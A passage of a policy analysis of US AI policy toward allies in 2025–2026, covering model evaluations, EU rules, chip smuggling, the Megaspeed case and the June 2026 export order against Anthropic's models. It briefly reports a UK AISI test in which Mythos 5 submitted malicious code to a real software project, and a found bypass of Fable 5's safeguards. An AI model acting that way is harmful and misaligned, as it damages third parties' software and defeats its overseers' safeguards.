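| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
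| A university mathematics competition | 96% | 96% |

On the last two tests, both models scored near the maximum, which can hide a real difference between them. The large gaps came from tests that were not in DeepSeek's own report, two of which used private questions. One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Another is that CAISI's choice of tests happened to suit American models, although CAISI had committed to those tests before seeing the results.

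Other estimates were similar. DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months, according to CFR, an American think tank, which also cites estimates of about seven months. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in September 2025 it had reported an American advantage on cost.

There is little sign that partner governments acted on these reports. Several had restricted DeepSeek long before the first one. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, Australia banned it from government devices in February, and South Korea suspended new downloads that month but let them resume in April. They relied on their own privacy and security rules, mostly out of concern about where users' data went. CAISI instead studied how the models themselves behave, which also affects people who run them on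 their own computers.

Britain came closest to adopting CAISI's findings because it helped produce them. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before it became free to download. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

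NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't be used to compare the models' safeguards. The British institute put its name to these measurements, but that did not commit the British government to Lutnick's view that countries should avoid foreign AI.

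### The European code of practice

Among its partners, Washington disagreed most sharply with the EU over AI rules. The EU's AI Act sets out duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how companies can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show in some other way that they comply.

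The American campaign began before the code was finished. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against foreign taxes and regulations that "discriminate" against American firms, as Kirkwood recounts. In April Bloomberg reported that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code as drafted, arguing that it would burden developers and went beyond the Act.

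The Commission published the code anyway on 10 July, about two months late. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act's scope.

Most of the leading American developers thus accepted a document their own government had opposed. Signing gave them a simpler way to show that they were meeting duties they already had. The safety chapter was also fairly familiar, since it requires the kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. Such frameworks were largely an American practice before the EU made them a way to comply with European law.

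### Why the EU delayed other parts of its law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The first group would otherwise have had to comply in August 2026. The postponement does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment also banned AI apps that generate fake nude images of real people.

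Some evidence suggests that American pressure contributed to the proposal. The tariff threats gave the Commission a reason to take Washington's concerns into account. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a pause after lobbying by technology companies and the Trump administration, and that EU officials had been discussing changes to the Act with Washington.

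But the domestic causes were older. In September 2024, before Trump's re-election, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, warned in a report on European competitiveness that the EU's digital rules were holding back its companies. European standards bodies were also late in writing the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply with the high-risk rules. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

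The Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability law on 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris. Officials weren't reacting to the speech, because the withdrawal was part of an annual work programme that must have taken weeks to prepare, but they may have anticipated American complaints.

The EU gave way to Washington mainly where its own companies and some member governments wanted it to. The American letter of April 2025 was about the code for general-purpose models, but the Commission published that code and kept the underlying duties. It postponed the high-risk rules, which would have affected European banks, manufacturers and employers as well as American software companies. American pressure may have made that delay easier to propose, or brought it forward.

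## 2025 and 2026: chips and data centres in partner countries

In South-East Asia and the Gulf, Washington worried more about who was using American chips than about how companies should test and document their models, which was the subject of its dispute with Brussels.

A host government that wants to match American policy on AI chips has to monitor them for as long as they are worth using. The Dutch government, by contrast, decides once whether to allow the export of a lithography machine, before it leaves the country. That machine weighs many tonnes, and the buyer needs ASML's engineers to install it. An AI server fits in a van, and any competent data-centre team can run it. Once the server is in Malaysia, its owner can resell it or rent it remotely to a customer in Beijing. The owner may also turn out to belong to a Chinese company.

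Host countries also have less reason to make the effort. They don't make the chips, so they have no technological lead to protect. They have also spent years attracting data centres, some of which depend on Chinese customers.

### Resale, ownership and rental

Resale is the simplest route for chips to reach China. A company buys servers for a data centre in Malaysia, then ships them to China. American law treats this as a re-export, which needs a licence just as a direct sale would, even if no American is involved. The rule is hard to enforce because these shipments are hard to detect.

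**Ownership** is a different issue because the chips stay in the partner country. For example, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary might buy servers and run them in Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that such sales still need a licence, because the requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Exporters therefore have to trace a Malaysian customer's ownership up to its ultimate parent.

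Renting chips abroad was legal in most cases until November 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, where their company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried 60 hard drives of training data because sending it over the internet would have taken months. The May 2026 guidance would not have stopped them, since their company bought no chips.

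Host governments have laws against some forms of resale, but have mostly left ownership and rental to Washington:

| | United States | Singapore | Malaysia | UAE and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale to China | Licence | Fraud law, if the buyer lied to the supplier | Permit since July 2025 | Conditions attached to American licences |
| Chinese-owned buyer | Licence since November 2023 | No matching rule | No matching rule | Conditions attached to American licences |
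| Remote use by Chinese companies | Licence for large volumes since November 2026 | No matching rule | No matching rule | Conditions attached to American licences |

### Singapore

In February 2025, Tan See Leng, Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Singapore enforces export controls agreed by many countries but has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral ones. Tan added that the government would not tolerate companies using their links to Singapore to get round those controls by deceit.

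Nine days later prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about $390 million. The men allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would end up with the servers, a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. Charging fraud lets prosecutors act without adopting the American rules, because they don't have to prove that the servers reached China or that sending them there would have been illegal.

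The approach lets Singapore punish much of the conduct that worries US officials while deciding for itself what is a crime. But it applies only when someone has deceived the supplier. It does not cover a supplier that knows where the servers are going and sells them anyway, or a Chinese-owned company that buys chips openly and keeps them in Singapore.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong kept to this position in November 2026. American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, under American law, but Wong said his government was looking at "whether Megaspeed might have breached any Singapore laws", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

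### Malaysia

Malaysia went further on 14 July 2025, when its trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting American high-performance AI chips or moving them through Malaysia to another country. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a section of the 2010 Strategic Trade Act that covers unlisted items. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

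The timing suggests that American pressure had an effect. The United States was negotiating tariffs with Malaysia, and Bloomberg had reported earlier that month that American officials were drafting restrictions on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand.

The rule is more useful for punishing smugglers than for finding them, because a smuggler will probably describe the servers as something else rather than notify the ministry. Malaysian officials no longer need to show that a shipment broke American law, only that it left without a Malaysian permit.

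Malaysia did not restrict the use of chips that stayed in the country, so Chinese companies could still rent them. The trade agreement in which Malaysia promised to align with American controls never took effect. By November 2026, Malaysian and Singaporean authorities were stepping up their investigations of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

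### The Gulf agreements

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed American licences to build large data centres, which gave Washington more power over them than it had over Malaysia. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirati government agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. In return, it could plan a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing capacity.

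Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. The same month, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had already begun to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and Humain's chief executive promised not to buy from Huawei.

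These are mostly commitments by two companies. Neither government has publicly copied the American control list or barred Chinese cloud companies, and Alibaba operates in both countries. The detailed security terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they are stricter than those in the Framework of January 2025, which included guard patrols and windowless server rooms.

Enforcement may still work better here than in Malaysia, because the campus will take years to fill and BIS can refuse the next batch of chips if it objects to what happened to the last one. This power will shrink as the data centres fill up, and it depends on Washington being willing to delay projects that American companies are counting on.

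### How many chips reach China

There is now evidence that AI chips have been diverted, although estimates of how many vary enormously. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no such evidence.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. The range is so wide because they worked largely from press reports, which cover only some smuggling cases, and nobody knows what share.

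The $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade offers a different method. If all of that were smuggled AI servers, and each chip cost about $35,000 including its share of the server, the number would be:

$$\frac{\$3.2\ \text{billion}}{\$35{,}000} \approx 91{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The price is a rough assumption, and some of the gap may come from ordinary servers or differences in how customs officers classify goods. But the method also misses chips that came through other countries and anything Chinese customs never recorded.

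Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. Tom's Hardware reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, which would contain about 7,300 chips if each had the usual eight. The Taiwanese reporter 黃 (2026) writes in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that by mid-November 2026 American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. These are charges rather than convictions, and the total depends on both how much smuggling there is and how many investigators the government assigns.

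Nvidia's accounts are a poor guide to where its chips go, because they record revenue by where customers are billed. Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the 2025 financial year, but Tan told parliament that chips physically delivered there made up less than 1%.

My best reading of all this would put the true figure for 2024 in the tens of thousands at least.

### The Megaspeed case

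Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Liang (2026), *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. At $35,000 a chip, that is about 130,000 chips. This total covers everything the affiliates imported, so it is not comparable with the middle CNAS estimate of smuggling, although the two numbers are close. How much of the hardware went on to China, if any, is unresolved.

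American officials gave their account on 16 November 2026 in the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). As 黃 summarises it, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS and Singaporean officers jointly inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, who had run it. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges and gave no figure for diverted chips.

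A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One was Apex, a Singaporean company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. BIS can list a company based on risk, and it cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that this is not a finding that diversion occurred.

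Most of the other claims about Megaspeed are allegations. The company denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Wong said that Singapore had investigated Alice Huang but released her because there was no basis for prosecution. American officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Press reports also alleged that the Commerce Department's investigation stalled after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice departments dispute this and say the transfer to the Justice Department was a normal step after the inspection, according to 吳 (2026), *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*.

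If a count finds every chip still in its data centre, Megaspeed did not resell them, but Chinese companies may have been using them there all along. Such use was not generally a violation before November 2026.

The political reaction to the case outpaced the evidence. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expected the scandal to push three stalled or slow-moving chip bills into the annual defence bill.

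### What the November rule asks of data centres

BIS issued its rule on remote use on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for a regulator to credit its own rule to other agencies, and partners who want changes may now be unsure which agency to approach.

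An operator can't avoid the rule's limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese-owned customers by spreading them over several sites, because BIS adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents Chinese companies 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in a linked data centre in Thailand:

$$(500 + 400) \times 15{,}800 \approx 14.2\ \text{million TPP}$$

Neither site is over the limit alone, but together they are.

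The duty also continues after the sale. If an operator bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to Chinese ones, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of such earlier arrangements contestable.

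The rule is less strict than it first looks because the Bureau of Industry and Security will judge applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, deals with resale. It would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location before a company could export them. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be or that someone had tampered with it.

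One method is the timing check that BIS had suggested in the Framework. The chip signs its reply to a nearby server with a secret key, so that no other device can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can be no farther away than:

$$\frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times 0.010\ \text{s}}{2} = 1{,}000\ \text{km}$$

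China is nearly twice as far away, so the chip is not there. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. The check is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that one is missing. It also can't show who owns or rents the chip, so a Chinese company training a model in Johor would pass.

That is why Congress was also considering a licence requirement for remote access. The House had already passed a separate bill to extend export controls to such access. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill text released on 8 December includes chip-tracking duties and would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. This would put into law something like the November rule, which a later administration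 could otherwise withdraw.

### Sovereignty, privacy and commerce

Host governments would probably find location checks easier to accept than licences for remote access. The chip's maker can do most of the checking, and a government that already bans unlicensed re-exports, as Malaysia does, gets help enforcing its own rule. Accepting a remote-access licence is a bigger concession, because it gives Washington a say over a contract between a Malaysian operator and a customer in the same country, even though no goods cross a border. Singapore's objection to enforcing other countries' unilateral controls applies fully to such a licence.

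Operators will also have to collect information that their customers may not want to share, including who ultimately owns them and, if the operator relies on the exemption for recommendation systems, roughly what they are running. Location checks reveal much less, but they can still cause suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied having. A host with many Chinese customers could face similar questions.

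The commercial complaint may be the hardest for Washington to answer. In the five countries that BIS singled out, local companies need a licence to buy advanced chips, but American-owned companies do not. The remote-access rule treats them equally, since both need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. But it is hard to see why a Singaporean bank's data centre should be a greater smuggling risk than an American start-up's. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list at any time.

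## April to November 2026: controls on AI models and the renewed argument over testing

BIS wrote its data-centre rules to keep computing power away from Chinese companies. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreigners, including those from allied countries, from using its two newest AI models. It lifted the order after 18 days. Allied governments had already spent two months trying to get access to an earlier version.

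### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced that earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, in early April. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their own code before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June.

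The White House influenced who got the model before any licence rule applied. *Anthropic to brief leading finance ministries, central banks*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic restricted distribution at the White House's request. However, the company agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on the flaws after Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked it to.

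Britain got more access to Claude Mythos than any other ally. Its AI Security Institute tested the model, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had only talked with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The British government also negotiated supervised access for banks through the institute, an arrangement that Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026) described as unique outside the United States. On 16 April Anthropic said British financial institutions would have the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

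Japan sought access through the US government. Three Japanese banks reportedly received it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*.

Anthropic initially refused EU regulators access. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that the EU would, if needed, make sure it got access once the AI Office's enforcement powers under EU law began in August. Anthropic's rival OpenAI had meanwhile offered the EU its own latest model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Around 1 June, Anthropic gave way and invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing. The two sides had still not settled the terms, including how much Anthropic would see of the EU's own systems, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*.

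On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, provided each met the company's security requirements. The countries reportedly included Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea (Glenbrook, *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government received access the same month.

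One reason for Britain's head start may be that its institute cannot punish developers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, observes that developers hesitate to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is a regulator. The British institute had also been testing Anthropic's models since 2024.

### Eighteen days in June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order invites developers to show certain new models to the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Its text specifies that it creates no licensing requirement. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had pushed for that provision because he thought licensing would let the biggest developers shape the rules in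 their favour. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export-control law to impose a licence requirement.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, which pass risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains.
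- **12 June.** At 5:21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included.
- **13–14 June.** The British government lobbied the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.
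- **15 June.** Anthropic met Commerce officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.
- **16 June.** Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. G7 leaders were meeting in Évian, France.
- **18 June.** Members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department with questions about its new use of export controls.
- **23 June.** Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.
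- **26 June.** A second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The partial opening of 26 June meant that a German engineer at a listed American power company could get access to Mythos before any German power company. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could still change the list "at any time".

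### Is using a model an export?

BIS can use a confidential "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter lets officials act quickly, without drafting a rule or asking for comments. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

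Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second power is an odd basis for cutting off Canada, and the letter did not explain the connection.

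Under the order, whether someone needed a licence to use Fable 5 depended on their location and nationality. An American in Ohio did not need one. A French citizen with permanent residence there did not need one either, because the regulations treat permanent residents like citizens. A French citizen in Ohio on a temporary visa did, because releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Anyone in Paris also needed a licence.

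All this assumes that using a model counts as exporting it. The unenforced 2025 control on model weights had not restricted use over the internet, but the June order did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the arguments:

1. A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology. A user of Fable 5 types a request and reads an answer, but never sees the weights or the code.
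2. The government could reply that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Access might then amount to release.
3. BIS's existing rules point the other way. They exempt the finished form of a program from the deemed-export rule, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. They also say that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

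Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The objections are strong, particularly regarding foreigners inside the United States. But because of the penalties, a company that receives such a letter has to comply before disputing it. BIS tied its November rule on renting computing power to exports of the chips themselves, which gives that rule a stronger legal basis.

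### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. Officials later said that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. In Axios' *Scoop*, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks. Anonymous sources also mentioned a fear that a group linked to China would exploit the weakness, but nobody has confirmed this.

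Anthropic answered that the finding was narrow and gave users nothing new. In its tests, many weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the American government, the British institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch and found no general way around them. The company said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to define that power with clear technical criteria. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked for an end to the controls.

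If Anthropic is right about Kimi, the order denied British hospitals a capability that a hacker could get free from China, though Anthropic is an interested party. Officials had some reason to be nervous. On 2 June the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. It released Fable 5 a week later. Three days after the release, officials could hardly know whether one narrow weakness was the only one.

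They lacked a fair way to decide how serious it was. CAISI is part of the department that sent the letter, but the known trigger for the letter was a report from another company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI's researchers later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a "supply chain risk" in March after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. Ball also found it absurd to sell advanced chips to China while barring Britain from American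 models. Neither explanation would reassure an ally. The order covered the Netherlands and Japan even though they had matched American export controls, and matching them would not have helped if the real dispute was between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to search for security weaknesses and fix them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often.

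Ending the licence requirement did not immediately restore everyone's access. On 30 June Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the government over which foreign Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5. In practice Washington was again influencing distribution informally, as it had in April.

### What allied governments did about it

Britain and the EU first tried to get the models back by lobbying Washington for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). In public, politicians talked mostly about independence. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the country's own AI capability the central question for its defence. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared relying on one AI provider to the hidden risks behind the 2008 financial crisis. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the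 European Parliament, said the order showed that Washington saw Europe "as an enemy".

Much of the spending that commentators linked to the order was older:

| | Under way before 12 June | Said or done afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £500 million fund for British AI developers; plan for AI hardware announced in April | Request for an exemption |
| EU | Technological Sovereignty Package of 3 June | Request for an exemption; calls to share computing power with Canada, Britain and others |
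| France | Palantir contract renewed in late 2025 | Civil-service tool based on the French developer Mistral; plan to replace Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency |
| Canada | Carney's proposed coalition of "middle powers" | Carney's warnings at the G7 |

The clearest link between the Anthropic order and an ally's policy is in France. On 16 June Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that civil servants would get an AI tool based on Mistral's technology, and that a French company would replace the American software firm Palantir at the intelligence agency. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Lecornu gave the order as a reason for France to have its own tools. The announcement came only four days after the order, so the French government had probably planned both changes already and found a good moment to announce them.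 Palantir replied that its contract was still in force.

The EU's package is far larger. Its target is about €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, AI and software, and it would triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, said the Commission had weakened the package under American pressure. If she is right, Washington slowed Europe's move away from American technology shortly before giving Europe a new reason for it.

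Around the same time in Britain, BAE Systems, Thales UK and other companies announced a project to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. But Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham, who was about to replace Keir Starmer as prime minister.

Carney's coalition would include Japan and South Korea, which could bargain with their companies' place in the chip supply chain. But both countries also have an interest in staying close to Washington, since they have joined Pax Silica and signed technology agreements with the Trump administration. Japanese banks had also just benefited from a direct approach to the US Treasury. A government that thinks it can get its own exemption has less reason to join a coalition, at least until Washington turns it down, as it did Britain.

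The order is a quick test of the main objection to Farrell and Newman's theory, which is that power over a network weakens with use. Demand for alternatives rose, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" number of enquiries within days, though enquiries don't always lead to contracts. Mistral's models were behind the American ones, so nobody could replace Fable 5 with an equally good European model in June. The controls ended before most customers had to try.

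### American access to new models

The executive order of 2 June gave agencies until August to set up a formal process for assessing how well AI models can hack. The threshold that determines which models the process covers is classified, so a foreign government can't know in advance which ones the US government will want to see.

Developers began to cooperate before the process existed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its next models, which DW identifies as GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release, and had complained that such reviews were not sustainable. The system is voluntary, but after 12 June a developer that declined would have had to consider how the Commerce Department might respond.

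Anthropic promised more on 30 June. It will give government testers early access to its most advanced models and to their safeguards, send its own staff to help, share news of serious weaknesses quickly, and provide computing power for the government's research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score methods of getting round safeguards. The draft has four criteria:

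- **Capability gain**: how far the method takes a user beyond what other tools can already do.
- **Breadth**: how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of use**: how little skill and effort an attacker needs.
- **Discoverability**: how easily someone else could find the method.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could produce the same results, and low on breadth. A shared scale would not have stopped Lutnick from acting, but officials and allies could have checked his decision against it. However, four American companies and their partners are writing the scale, so it is another standard that partner governments may end up borrowing from industry.

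The executive order gives the American government access to models before allied institutes and companies, but it does not prevent developers from working with those institutes. Britain's institute, UK AISI, had access to Fable 5 before the launch, and to other American models for its joint test with CAISI in July. That month it also tested Mythos 5 with internet access and without its hacking safeguards, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute had therefore regained extensive access within weeks of the controls, but its mistake showed why a developer might be wary of granting it.

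The three main systems for examining American models differ as follows:

| | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Executive order, voluntary | AI Act, binding | Agreements with developers, voluntary |
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold | General-purpose models on the EU market | Those that developers agree to share |
| When | Up to 30 days before other partners | When the AI Office requires it | Before release in some cases, including Fable 5 |
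| If a developer refuses | No penalty in the order, though export controls are a threat | Possible fines | No penalty |

RUSI prefers the European basis because companies can read in public law what the AI Office may ask for. The American and European systems could also conflict. If the June licence requirement had lasted beyond August, the AI Office could have demanded access to Fable 5 while American law forbade Anthropic to provide it without a licence.

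### Trump in Shenzhen and Burnham's compact

On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, Trump opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust".

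The difference matters to partners because opposing "globalist" regulation would repeat what American officials had said in Tokyo and New Delhi, and would leave each country free to write its own laws. If the word was "robust", the complaint would also cover the EU's AI Act and any strict law in Britain or South Korea. Both versions go on to reject "anything to control and stifle" the technology, which sounds more like the broader objection. Trump announced no new measure, so American policy did not change that day.

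Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) notes that the speech came days after the new American limits on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The administration evidently does not count its own export controls as regulation that stifles AI, though Anthropic customers in Canada may have seen them that way in June.

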